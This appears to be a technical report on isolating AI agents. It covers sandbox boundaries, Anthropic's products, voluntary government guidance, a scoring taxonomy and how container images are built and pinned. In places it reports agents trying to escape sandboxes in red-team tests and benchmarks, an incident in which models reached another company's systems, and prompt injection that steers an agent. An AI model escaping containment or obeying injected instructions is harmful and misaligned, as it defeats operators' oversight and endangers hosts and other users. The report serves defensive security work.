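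Operators can also put one boundary inside another. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) calls Firecracker's jailer a second line of defence if somebody escapes a microVM, though the same notice reports a flaw in the jailer itself. Two imperfect layers are still better than one if an attacker needs a different flaw for each. However, the jailer relies on the same host kernel as the microVM, so a serious kernel flaw might defeat both. A firewall on another machine is more independent.

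The remaining option is to accept that the boundary may fail and keep nothing valuable on the host machine. The Trail of Bits researcher was willing to let a model attack his computer because it held nothing particularly important. A company can do the same with a dedicated server that has no customer data, passwords or other tenants, though it pays more because nobody else can use the spare capacity. The server also needs network limits. Vercel, which sells both microVMs and the firewall around them, points out that an agent doesn't have to break out of a microVM if its operator has overlooked a single network path.

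The Trail of Bits result at first seems to contradict Anthropic's report that its mature components held while its own proxy failed. Anthropic explains that well-resourced attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp long before AI agents existed, so it focused its review on the newer parts around them.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different situations. Most people who use Anthropic's products don't tell the model to break out, whereas Trail of Bits did, and gave it hours to try. The latest incident that Anthropic dates is also from February 2026, six months before the test. Anthropic's experience is a good guide to what tends to fail first in ordinary use, and reviewing new components first is still sensible. But a component's age is becoming a weaker guarantee of its security. Amazon lists Linux kernels from version 4.4, released in 2016, as affected by the October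 flaw, so the flaw survived about ten years of human review. The researchers who found it used GPT-5.6 Sol and put their model costs at under US$700, not counting their own time and expertise.

### Three designs from one company

Anthropic's three main agent products each have a different isolation boundary. Anthropic compares them by the drawbacks of isolation, how much they depend on the user's judgement, and where it expects damage to stop.

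| Product | Boundary | Cost | What the user must judge | Where damage should stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai code execution | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Starting a container | Nothing | The container |
| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox with permission prompts | Very little delay | Shell commands | The local project folder |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Starting a full virtual machine | Nothing | The folder connected to the machine |

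The last column describes the intention, since Claude Code's file tools and Cowork's local MCP servers run outside these boundaries.

### A developer's laptop

A developer who watches the agent and works on her own code can reasonably use an operating-system sandbox like Claude Code's. She has no other tenants to protect, so blocking access to her passwords and to unfamiliar websites helps her more than a separate kernel would. She should install system updates promptly because the sandbox depends on her laptop's kernel.

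A developer who runs an agent on her laptop should switch to a virtual machine if she leaves the agent unattended, opens a stranger's project or keeps credentials for important systems on the laptop. Anthropic offers a dev container for unattended work, but on a Linux laptop the container normally shares a kernel with everything else running there.

### A hosted interpreter for strangers

The argument against containers is strongest for a public service that runs anyone's code, because some users will be hostile and their code runs alongside other customers' code. An ordinary container is not enough here, and the practical choice is between gVisor, which Anthropic uses for claude.ai, and a microVM, which Vercel uses.

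Anthropic's guide rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent if the operator sets them up correctly, and says that a virtual machine is not automatically more secure. These ratings are Anthropic's judgement, not test results, and nobody can say with confidence which is stronger because, as Rashidi describes, there are no shared benchmarks. The workload may be a better basis for choosing between them. The guide estimates that gVisor can slow down programs that constantly open and close files by a factor of 10 to 200. Someone who builds large programs will notice this, but a user who wants a chart from a spreadsheet won't.

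In claude.ai, each session has its own file system, which Anthropic discards afterwards, so one user cannot leave anything there for the next. This also means that Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot access the user's own files. An operator of such a service should also be able to restart hosts at short notice, which is easier if sessions are short, and should keep long-lived passwords off the hosts in case someone breaches the isolation.

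Some vendors pay outsiders to attack their sandboxes. Vercel set aside $1 million for a two-week challenge that offered up to $50,000 per vulnerability and uncovered the October flaw. The challenge was partly publicity, but it produced better evidence than a vendor's description of its own design. Critics called the reward too small, and Google had paid $250,000 for an earlier escape from a KVM virtual machine. A challenge that finds nothing may only mean that people with a working attack could get more for it elsewhere.

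### A desktop agent for people who are not programmers

Anthropic gave Cowork a virtual machine so that its safety would not depend on users who cannot judge whether a shell command is safe. An operating-system sandbox should be enough if only the number of tenants mattered, because an office worker's computer also has a single user.

Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Two operate outside its kernel and would remain in place even if Claude's code gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine. Anthropic relies on these two, so it deliberately keeps the other four simple. It also uses Apple's and Microsoft's hypervisors instead of building its own, in line with its preference for mature components.

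The Trail of Bits test is only a modest reason to worry about this design. An attacker who hides instructions in a document might direct Claude to attack the hypervisor, but usually wants the documents, which are already in the connected folder. Most offices would benefit more from connecting few folders, keeping backups and restricting local MCP servers than from looking for a stronger virtual machine.

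### Evaluating a cyber-capable model

When a developer asks a model to break into systems, sometimes after removing the safeguards that would make it refuse, the model may spend hours looking for a way around any obstacle, including the sandbox. In that case, an ordinary virtual machine on a host that people also use for other work is no longer adequate.

AISI's benchmark is a useful example of how to test more safely. It puts each container in a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities, so a model that escapes the container is still confined. This worked for testing containers, but the benchmark doesn't cover attacks on the hypervisor. An evaluator of the strongest models therefore has to allow for the virtual machine failing too, and should run it on a dedicated host with no secrets and no route to the internet or the company's other systems.

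Trail of Bits also recommends limiting how long the agent runs, starting each run from a clean environment, and monitoring it. An unexpected crash deserves immediate attention, because in the benchmark's longer runs every failed attempt by Claude Mythos Preview left the sandbox unresponsive. An automatic restart would give the model another attempt and might destroy the evidence.

Evaluators should decide in advance who can stop a run and how. TechRadar's article recommends automatic shut-offs backed by a safety officer, because OpenAI and Hugging Face, the company whose systems the models had entered, took weeks to work through the evidence from July. The shut-off has to be outside both the sandbox and the host, so that a model that gets through both still cannot disable it.

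## What written standards ask for

A company that buys a sandbox for its agents will probably ask whether it meets a standard. People use that word for at least four things. A binding rule is a law, a regulation or a term in a contract, and whoever breaks it can face a penalty. Guidance is advice that readers are free to ignore, even when a government publishes it. A technical interface is an agreed way for one program to make requests of another. A scoring scheme scores products against fixed criteria so that buyers can compare them.

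There is now plenty of guidance on agent sandboxes, along with an early interface for one widely used platform and a scoring scheme that a single developer published for comment. The official texts on agents described below are voluntary. The broadest, written jointly by six government agencies, cites no law that sets a minimum strength for an agent's sandbox. Operators still have legal duties, since data protection law can apply to a company whose agent leaks customer records, whatever sandbox it used. A customer can also make a voluntary text binding by writing it into a contract.

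### Rules inherited from containers

Many agent sandboxes use container software that predates AI agents, so existing container standards apply to them. SP 800-190, the container security guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2017, advises operators to run containers of different sensitivity on separate hosts, to control which outside addresses containers can contact, and to store secrets outside the image and provide them to a container only when it runs.

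All of this is still sound, but the advice on secrets assumes a different kind of program. In 2017, a container usually ran software that its owner had chosen and intended to give the key to. Supplying the key at start-up protects it from anyone who copies the image. An operator running an agent can follow the guide and still expose the key to every command the model requests.

Kubernetes, the container-management system, runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers started as a unit. Its Pod Security Standards define three levels for pods, called privileged, baseline and restricted. Podala Narasimha recommends the restricted level wherever agents or their sandboxes run. This level blocks privileged containers, like the one in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, as well as access to the host's namespaces and mounts of the host's folders. These are the most direct ways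 to get from a compromised pod to the machine it runs on.

Administrators can set Kubernetes to reject any pod that breaks the chosen level, so compliance doesn't depend on people remembering the standard. But a pod can pass at the restricted level while sharing the host's kernel, having unrestricted internet access and keeping a cloud password in an environment variable. Podala Narasimha uses separate controls for the kernel and the network.

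### Six agencies and OWASP

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the passage on isolation, the agencies recommend that operators segment their systems to limit the damage when an agent fails, put high-risk agents in separate domains, and keep agents from writing to logs. Elsewhere they recommend sandboxes for testing before launch and as one way to restrict an agent during a phased roll-out. An appendix of prerequisites adds credentials that expire when the job is done and a sandboxed environment for the system's infrastructure.

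The agencies don't define a sandbox or say whether an ordinary container counts as one. One operator could run an agent in a container next to other customers' containers, another could use a microVM on a dedicated server, and both could claim to follow the guidance. Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because the text also covers agents that approve purchases or sort support requests, and many of those never run a shell command.

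The recommendation about logs is more useful because an operator can test it by trying to change a log from inside the sandbox. It also addresses a weakness that Pirch and colleagues found in their tests. The agencies' advice on human approval is harder to apply. They list outgoing network traffic as an action that might need approval, but a coding agent may make hundreds of connections in an hour, and reviewing each one could cause approval fatigue. An operator could instead have a person approve the list of permitted destinations once.

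ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is the strictest advice in the document, and it has little to do with sandboxes. Many companies that let a coding agent change their main product's source code have presumably decided not to follow it. ASD's ACSC and its partners also say that the "immaturity of relevant standards" makes agents riskier.

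OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, publishes a top ten for agentic applications. One entry is unexpected code execution, in which an agent runs code its operator never meant it to run. The remedies include running generated code in a sandbox with few privileges and limited network access. TechRadar considers OWASP's agent material useful as a checklist but says it can't be used to score products against each other. A developer can use the entry to check that they have considered the problem, but not to determine whether their sandbox is strong enough.

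### NIST's unfinished work on agents

In February 2026 NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) says the programme covers how agents work with other systems, how they prove their identity, and how to secure them. NIST will develop voluntary guidelines with industry, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, so the commentary overstates the effect of the launch when it says that agent risk has become a "regulatory compliance obligation". The guidelines may still become the minimum that customers and courts expect.

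NIST has so far produced more on agent identity than on agent isolation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, with minimal, temporary and revocable access, and should leave a record of its actions that it cannot alter. These principles would make a stolen token less useful and help an investigator find out which agent did what. They concern what an agent is authorised to do and don't specify whether it should run in a container or a virtual machine. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten, and it has yet to publish its detailed practice guide.

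Another NIST project, on control overlays, could come closer to a sandbox standard. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, and US federal agencies must select controls from it for their own systems. An overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to one kind of system. The catalogue already includes controls for network boundaries and process isolation, and an overlay for agents could specify how to apply them to the computer where tools run.

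NIST (2025) proposed such overlays in an August 2025 concept paper, with single agents and groups of agents among the use cases. Neither has a published draft yet. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as proposed when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. The only overlay text to download was an annotated outline for predictive AI, the kind that makes forecasts or classifications. A vendor therefore cannot yet comply with a NIST overlay for agents, even if it claims to.

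NIST renamed the project on the same day. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". "SI agent" in a recent federal document therefore means the same as "AI agent" in an older one, and doesn't refer only to unusually powerful systems.

### The October 2026 practices

The most specific official text on isolation is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the federal government's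 most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls it the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents, but that description overlooks the six-agency guidance from May.

The first practice consists of ten technical controls. Operators should give an agent only the access its task needs and, where possible, use each piece of infrastructure for a single run. They should limit network access to a strict allowlist if they can, and send any remaining traffic through a monitored gateway. They also need a way to stop an agent quickly. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them.

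An auditor could check much of this, for example by looking for reused machines or for traffic that bypasses the gateway. But none of the ten controls specifies what kind of boundary to use, so an ordinary container could satisfy the list. An operator who expects the agent to find vulnerabilities would have trouble defending that choice, though. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI showed that the gateway needs as much care as the sandbox.

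Later practices cover what to do once something has gone wrong. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should preserve the environment as far as an investigation needs it, and check that the allowlists, monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting the agents. Preserving the environment can conflict with the advice to use infrastructure only once. A script that deletes each machine as soon as a run ends may also delete the evidence, so the deletion should wait until the monitoring shows nothing unusual or somebody has saved a copy.

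The practices focus on what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. The agencies count actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed, so these are not control incidents. By the same logic, Anthropic's phishing exercise would not be one either. This distinction is useful to people who study how models behave. It is less useful to people who maintain sandboxes, because a sandbox has to hold whether or not the agent's actions were instructed, and a company that records only control incidents will miss some of its sandbox's failures.

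Other governments are adding their own advice. *Securing AI testing environments*, from ASD's ACSC, covers the same setting as the October practices. Kervin (2026), in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, reports new Canadian federal recommendations for organisations on restricting agents' access and limiting the damage if something goes wrong.

### An interface for requesting a sandbox

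The Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox defines a type of request called `Sandbox`, which a developer or harness submits to Kubernetes to describe the environment it needs. A program called a controller then creates the environment and keeps it available under a stable name. Extensions let an operator save a description as a template. A harness can then claim a sandbox from the template, possibly one that is already running. A harness that uses this interface can work with different clusters without separate code for each.

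Podala Narasimha gives an example of a carefully written request. It identifies the image by its digest and limits the sandbox to one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary disk space. It also removes all Linux administrator capabilities, makes the root file system read-only, and withholds the token that would let code in the sandbox log in to Kubernetes. A separate field, `runtimeClassName`, selects gVisor, or, with a different value on Microsoft's Kubernetes service, a Kata virtual machine.

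If the developer leaves that field out, Kubernetes still accepts the request and uses the cluster's default runtime, which is normally one for ordinary containers. The cluster's administrator decides which runtime the name in the field refers to. Network access is set separately, and Podala Narasimha's design controls it with network policies outside the request. Two companies could therefore both truthfully say that they use Agent Sandbox while one runs its agents on a shared kernel with open internet access and the other runs them in virtual machines without internet access.

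Because the interface leaves the isolation strength open, an operator can replace gVisor with Kata by changing one field, without changing the harness. An organisation that wants a minimum strength can add that requirement separately. Kubernetes can check the contents of each request, so an administrator could have it reject any `Sandbox` that doesn't name an approved runtime. The version in Podala Narasimha's example is labelled "alpha", which in Kubernetes means the interface may still change.

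### The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy

None of these texts gives buyers a way to compare two products. Vendors sometimes offer rough grades. Anthropic, for example, rates gVisor and virtual machines "excellent", its own sandbox runtime "good" and Docker containers "setup dependent". These grades compare technologies, so a virtual machine would still be rated "excellent" if it were full of customers' passwords. TechRadar looked for something more precise and found mostly schemes for related problems. The Cloud Security Alliance has levels from "Intern" to "Principal" for how much an agent may do on its own, and the research organisation RAND has five security levels for protecting a model's weights from theft.

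The exception was georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* from March 2026, presented as a first version that still needed community review. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, action governance (rules about which operations an agent may perform) and records of what the agent did. It scores each layer from 0 to 4 for strength and from 0 to 3 for how fine the control is, from an on-off switch to rules that depend on the content of a request. It also tags products by the systems they run on.

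The strength scale depends on how a restriction works:

- 0 means that nothing enforces it.
- 1 means that code in the sandbox can ignore it, as with a variable that points programs to a proxy when other routes are open.
- 2 means that separate software enforces it and the operator can change it.
- 3 means that the kernel enforces it and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4 means that the thing to protect is absent from the sandbox, or that a hardware-backed boundary such as a virtual machine's separates the code from it.

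The taxonomy then applies fixed rules to rate how well a product handles each of seven threats. Data exfiltration, in which an agent reads private data and sends it out, counts as addressed only if files, network and credentials each score at least 2. If only one or two of them reach that score, the rating is "partial".

Two invented set-ups show how this works. In both, the agent has open internet access, no rules govern its operations, and the only record is when the sandbox started and stopped. The first is a plain container with the project folder mounted, no memory limit, and an API key in an environment variable. The second is a Firecracker microVM with a copy of the project on its own disk, a fixed amount of memory, and a proxy outside the VM that adds the API key to requests. The scores below follow the taxonomy's scoring file, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*.

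| Layer | Container | MicroVM | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 2 | 4 | Shared kernel; separate kernel |
| Resource limits | 0 | 4 | None; fixed when the machine starts |
| Files | 2 | 4 | Project folder only; separate disk |
| Network | 0 | 0 | Open in both |
| Credentials | 0 | 4 | Key readable; key never enters |
| Action governance | Not addressed | Not addressed | No rules in either |
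| Records | 1 | 1 | Start and stop only |

Some of the container's scores need judgement. The file gives 2 to a container that relies on namespaces and control groups, and 3 to one that also has a seccomp filter, which Docker adds by default. But it also tells scorers to assume 2 for a container on a shared kernel unless they have evidence of something like gVisor, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. TechRadar's summary of the scale puts namespaces at 3. The mounted folder would score 3 by itself, but a layer that depends on the compute boundary cannot score higher than that boundary. The author gave E2B a 1 for a similar key arrangement, but a 1 would make no difference here because both 0 and 1 are below the threshold.

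Both set-ups get a "partial" verdict for data exfiltration. This is generous for the container, since one command could read the key and send it anywhere. The microVM protects the key, but the agent can still send the whole project to a stranger. The seven scores are therefore much more informative than the verdict. If the operator adds an allowlist that the host enforces, the network score rises to 3 and the microVM passes. With the same allowlist, the container stays at "partial" until someone also removes the key from its environment.

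A system can pass and still let data out. Claude Cowork would probably have scored at least 2 on all three layers before the reported leak through an approved domain. An allowlist of domains gets only 2 out of 3 for fineness because it doesn't inspect content. That score might have been a sign of the problem, but the threat rule doesn't use it.

The rule can also be too strict. An offline container with a key in its environment gets only "partial", although according to the taxonomy's own checklist for buyers, disabling the network eliminates exfiltration "in one step". The checklist seems more accurate, provided nothing else carries files out of the sandbox. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Podala Narasimha discusses, rests on a similar idea. Serious harm usually needs a session that combines untrusted input, access to something sensitive, and a way to communicate or change things outside,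 so removing any one limits the damage. Requiring all three of the taxonomy's layers makes more sense as a safeguard in case one fails.

### How far to trust the scores

The author had published scores for 26 products, and TechRadar points out that nearly all the scores come from reading documentation. The scoring file calls such results preliminary and requires a label for the quality of the evidence, from hands-on tests down to inference from blog posts. Someone copying a score into a sales presentation can easily leave out that label.

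georgebuilds gives Claude Code's local sandbox a 3 for compute isolation, but that score depends on the configuration. By default, Claude Code can ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and the taxonomy's rules limit a layer with such an escape hatch to 1. The 3 is therefore defensible only for a configuration that forbids these reruns. The scoring file does base the published score on what a product can do once configured, so a user who keeps the defaults gets weaker isolation than the 3 indicates. The seven layers also have no place to record which parts of an agent are inside the sandbox, so the 3 doesn't account for the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers that run on the host.

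A different problem at the top of the scale is that compute isolation scores depend on the type of mechanism, without any test of how often it fails. Every microVM gets a 4, and gVisor gets a 3. The October 2026 kernel flaw exposed microVM hosts even though the microVM design earns a 4.

The taxonomy scores a combination of two products by taking the higher score at each layer. In its example, E2B scores 1 for credentials and a policy tool named Warden scores 2, so the pair scores 2. This assumes that the products don't interfere with each other, which isn't always true. Claude Code's shell sandbox, for instance, works only in a weaker mode inside an ordinary container.

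The project therefore offers a small program that tests all seven layers from inside a sandbox, and recommends running it again after combining products. Its results are better evidence than documentation, but the program can check only what is visible to code in the sandbox. According to *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, the program can wrongly report no isolation for some virtual machines, cannot detect monitoring on the host, and gives no credentials score if it finds no credentials to test.

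TechRadar's main criticism is that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after a sandbox fails, such as shutting the agent down, replacing stolen credentials or restoring damaged systems. The October practices cover some of this, so an operator could use the two together. The records layer has a related gap. It measures how complete the logs are and how hard they are to alter, but not how quickly a warning reaches a person, so a product can get full marks even if nobody looks at its logs for a week.

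## What a reference image is and how one is built

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy scores the limits around a sandbox, but none of its seven layers covers the software inside, which comes from the image. Two agents in sandboxes with the same limits can get different results if one image has an older compiler, and one may be easier to attack if its image includes a program with a known flaw.

### Terms that people mix up

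Developers usually build an image by extending an existing one, which Docker's *Base images* calls the base image. The build recipe, called a Dockerfile, specifies the base image in a `FROM` instruction. Any image can serve as a base, so the term describes an image's role rather than its contents.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base image | An image that another image extends | `ubuntu:24.04` |
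| Reference image | An image or recipe that a vendor publishes as a working example | codex-universal |
| Production image | The image that a live service runs | `universal`, in OpenAI's Codex cloud service |
| Template | Configuration files, a sandbox description or a finished image, depending on the product | `docker/sandbox-templates:codex` |
| Dev container | A container set up for writing and testing code | One that an editor starts from `devcontainer.json` |
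| Snapshot | The saved state of a running environment | A paused microVM |

"Template" is the most confusing term because it has several meanings. Development Containers' *Dev Container Templates reference* uses it for a package of source files from which a tool builds a container. Docker uses it for the finished images in its Sandboxes product, and the Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox uses it for a saved description of a sandbox. A developer who copies a dev container template gets build instructions, which may install whatever versions are current on the day of the build, whereas Docker's templates contain programs that Docker has already installed.

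A dev container's settings are in a file called `devcontainer.json`, usually in the project's `.devcontainer` folder. According to Development Containers, developers can also add Features, which are reusable pieces of installation code for a particular language or tool.

"Production image" can also mean an image without the compilers and debuggers that a finished program doesn't need. Docker's *Building best practices* suggests using a slimmer base image of this kind for production and another for building and testing. This advice only partly suits a coding agent, because the agent compiles and tests code in production. Its production image therefore resembles an ordinary program's development image.

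### How close codex-universal is to Codex

OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs its cloud tasks in the `universal` image. For details of its contents, OpenAI's *Cloud environments* refers developers to codex-universal, a public recipe and image that they can test on their own computers. *codex-universal* (2025) describes the public image as similar to the one Codex uses but "not an identical environment". The one-line summary on the same project page, "Base docker image used in Codex environments", suggests that the two are the same, but the longer statement is more specific and therefore safer to rely on.

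OpenAI doesn't list the differences, but some would exist even if the images were identical. In the cloud, OpenAI copies the user's repository into a new container and runs a setup script with internet access. Before the agent starts, OpenAI removes the secrets the script could use, and the agent gets internet access only if the user allows it. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy. The command OpenAI suggests for running codex-universal locally does none of this. It mounts the developer's current folder, so an agent started in that container could change the original files. Docker would also normally give the agent internet access.

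An image's contents can also depend on the processor type. According to a later edition of OpenAI's *codex-universal*, OpenAI builds the image for two processor types, amd64 and arm64, but runs only the amd64 version itself. The arm64 version leaves out the Swift language because of a bug in an installation tool. A developer with a recent Mac would normally download the arm64 version, so a Swift project could work in the cloud but not locally. If the developer requests the amd64 version instead, Docker can often run it by emulating that processor.

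codex-universal is therefore useful for finding out why a setup script or a test fails. It is poor evidence of how well OpenAI's cloud isolates an agent, since most of that isolation is outside the image. Other companies also use codex-universal as a base. MinIO's *OpenAI Codex / Agents SDK*, for example, describes an agent image built on top of it.

### A recipe of seven lines

The following Dockerfile builds a small agent image. The program `example-agent` is invented, but the rest would work as written.

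```
FROM ubuntu:24.04
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y --no-install-recommends ca-certificates curl git
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y --no-install-recommends nodejs npm
RUN npm install -g example-agent
RUN useradd --create-home agent
USER agent
CMD ["example-agent"]
```

The first line sets Ubuntu Linux 24.04 as the base. The second installs system packages, including the version control tool Git. The third adds the language runtime Node.js and its package manager, npm, and the fourth uses npm to install the agent. The fifth creates an account without administrator rights, and the sixth switches to it. The last line sets the command that runs when a container starts. For each `RUN` line, Docker runs the command in a temporary container started from the result so far, then saves the files that changed.

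Docker recommends a small base image from a trusted source, because every extra package can bring flaws, and suggests Alpine Linux, which takes up less than 6 MB. But a small base leaves an offline agent with fewer tools. Alpine also uses a different C library from Ubuntu's, so many programs compiled for Ubuntu don't run on it. Cloudflare's *Dockerfile reference* lists an Alpine variant among its sandbox images. This variant includes a separately built version of Cloudflare's sandbox program but not Node.js or Python.

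The fourth line is unnecessary if the harness runs outside the sandbox. Cloudflare's images contain a small server that receives requests from an outside program. Developers can extend one of these images or copy just the server into their own image.

### Layers and digests

The Open Container Initiative (OCI) publishes the image format that Docker and most other container tools support. An image in this format consists mainly of layers, which are archives of file changes. Each of the four `RUN` lines above produces a layer on top of Ubuntu's. The `USER` and `CMD` lines change no files, so Docker records them in a separate configuration file. If the Ubuntu base has one layer, the finished image has five.

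A layer can also delete a file from an earlier one. OCI marks the deletion with an empty file that has the deleted file's name, prefixed with `.wh.`. Programs in the container can no longer access the deleted file, but it remains in the earlier layer, and anyone who downloads the image can extract it. This exposes any password that a developer copies into the image on one line of the recipe and deletes on the next. Docker warns that environment variables set in a recipe have the same problem.

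The digest identifies the image by its exact content. To calculate it, a tool puts the bytes through a hash function, normally SHA-256, which turns any amount of data into 64 hexadecimal characters. In practice, nobody can find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. OCI defines the digest *D* of content *C* as follows, where *H* is the hash function:

*D* = algorithm name + ":" + Encode(*H*(*C*))

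A tool builds up the digest of a whole image in three steps:

1. It hashes the uncompressed archive of each layer.
2. It writes these hashes, in order, into the configuration file next to the settings, and hashes that file.
3. It lists the configuration file and the stored layers, each with its digest and size, in a third file called the manifest. The hash of the manifest is the image's digest.

If one byte of Git changes, the hash of its layer changes, and so do the configuration file and the manifest. The image's digest therefore covers everything in the image, although the tool calculates it only from the manifest, which is a short list. An image for several types of processor has a manifest for each type and an index that lists the manifests. The index has its own digest.

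A layer's hash doesn't depend on the layers below it. OCI therefore also defines a chain ID, which identifies a layer together with everything below it. For a base *A* and a second layer *B*, where DiffID means the hash from the first step:

ChainID(*A*) = DiffID(*A*)
ChainID(*A*|*B*) = Digest(ChainID(*A*) + " " + DiffID(*B*))

The same layer on a different base has a different chain ID, so a tool that checks the chain ID will detect a replaced base.

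A tag such as `24.04` is a name that the publisher can later move to a different image. Someone who knows the right digest can download an image from an untrusted server, recalculate the digest and check that the two match. The known digest must come from a trusted source, since one copied from an attacker's website will match the attacker's image. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* gives no digest for `universal`, so readers cannot use one to check whether a copy of codex-universal matches that image.

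### The same recipe a month later

A rebuild a month later may change nothing. Docker saves the result of each line and reuses it if that line and everything before it are unchanged. On the developer's computer, the rebuild might finish in a second and still contain last month's Git. A build server without saved results would run every line again, so the same recipe would produce a different image.

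Docker has separate options for the two kinds of stale content. `--pull` checks for a newer base image, while `--no-cache` runs every line again but doesn't fetch a newer base. A developer who wants everything to be current needs both. With both options, the recipe would give roughly this result:

| Line | What the new build does | Likely difference |
|---|---|---|
| `FROM` | Fetches the image that the tag `24.04` now points to | Security fixes in Ubuntu |
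| System packages | Installs the versions Ubuntu now offers | Mostly small fixes |
| Node.js and npm | Installs the versions Ubuntu now offers | Mostly small fixes |
| Agent program | Installs the newest release and the packages it needs | Anything from a small fix to different behaviour |
| Account | Creates the same account | Dates only |
| `USER` and `CMD` | Records the same settings | None |

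How much a tag's content changes depends on its publisher. In Docker's example, `alpine:3.21` first points to version 3.21.1 and, three months later, to version 3.21.4. OpenAI has made larger changes to codex-universal under the tag `latest`. In June 2025, the image had one version of Java and one of Ruby. The later edition has seven versions of Java and three of Ruby, and adds PHP, Erlang and Elixir, but the download command is the same.

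Even the account line produces a new digest, because layers record when each file last changed and Linux stores the date of an account's last password change. The configuration file normally includes the image's creation time as well. Docker's early image specification noted that archives with identical files have different hashes if their timestamps differ. Developers can avoid this by setting fixed dates, but that takes deliberate work. Otherwise, a different digest shows only that some byte has changed, which may have nothing to do with the software.

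Published recipes often mix fixed and moving versions. Cloudflare's example of a custom image specifies exact versions for three Python libraries but none for Node.js and Ubuntu packages. Fedora Magazine's recipe for running Claude Code in a microVM installs the agent with a script from Anthropic's website and doesn't specify a version. The recipe puts this line before the system packages so that adding a package doesn't trigger another download of the agent. However, this order also keeps an old agent in the image until somebody changes an earlier line or clears the saved results.

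### What pinning fixes and what it freezes

To pin the base image, the developer adds its digest to the first line, as in `FROM ubuntu:24.04@sha256:...`, with 64 characters in place of the dots. Docker then uses that exact image even if Ubuntu moves the tag. The tag stays only to help readers.

For the agent program, the developer can use a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package, including those that other packages need. The developer would copy the lock file into the image and replace `npm install -g example-agent` with `npm ci`, which installs only what the file lists. Specifying versions for only the main packages isn't enough. Cloudflare's example specifies the version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, but not the versions of all the packages TensorFlow needs.

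Ubuntu's own packages have no standard lock file. Developers can write a version number after each package's name, but Ubuntu removes superseded versions from its main archive, so a recipe that works today may fail in a few months. Installing from a dated copy of the archive is more reliable.

With these pins, a rebuild installs the same software, and the developer has a record of what went into the image. The digest may still differ because of the dates. Anyone who needs exactly the same image each time, for example to compare two models fairly, should build it once, store it and start every sandbox from its digest.

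Pinning also preserves flaws. Suppose a developer builds the image on 1 March, and Ubuntu releases a fix for a serious flaw in Git on 12 March. An unpinned build from scratch on 1 April includes the fix, along with a new release of the agent that might break something. A pinned build keeps the agent the developer tested but also the flawed Git, which could matter a great deal if the agent uses Git to download strangers' projects. Docker acknowledges that pinning a base means "opting out of automated security fixes", and adds that most people probably want those fixes.

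Running an update command doesn't necessarily install a newer image. DigitalOcean's *Codex Universal* (2026) describes a ready-made server with codex-universal pinned by digest. The server's update script downloads the same pinned image again and restarts the container, so the content doesn't change until somebody enters a new digest.

Docker has a tool called Docker Scout that compares a pinned digest with the one the tag now points to. If they differ, it can propose a change to the recipe for the developer to test and accept. This seems better than either extreme, as long as someone reads the proposals. It covers only the base image, so the developer needs a similar check for the lock file and the Ubuntu packages. Containers that are already running don't receive any of these updates and have to be replaced.

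### From a container image to a virtual machine

To turn a container image into a disk for a virtual machine, a tool unpacks the layers in order, applies the deletions they record, and copies the resulting files into a single file formatted as a disk. Each virtual machine then gets either its own writable copy or a shared read-only disk with separate storage for its changes. Some microVM tools instead share the unpacked folder directly with the guest.

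A virtual machine also needs a kernel with drivers for its virtual devices. Firecracker loads the kernel from a separate file, while a full virtual machine usually has it on the disk with a boot loader, the small program that starts the kernel. The kernel then needs a first process to mount the file systems, configure the network and start the agent or a server that accepts commands. Pinning the container image doesn't pin this kernel, so the operator has to track and update it separately.

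The operator must also decide how much memory and how many processors to provide. OCI's format has fields for memory and processor shares, but only for compatibility with older images. Fedora Magazine starts the microVM with 4 GiB of memory and four processors, and warns that the defaults are too small and can cause the system to kill programs.

Some settings may get lost in the conversion. With the tool in Fedora Magazine's article, a microVM ignores the `USER` line and starts as the administrator. The agent in the seven-line recipe above would therefore run with full rights inside the guest, despite the recipe's `USER` line. The article's solution is a start script that switches to the unprivileged account. Checking the account from inside a running sandbox whenever an image moves between runtimes would catch this problem.

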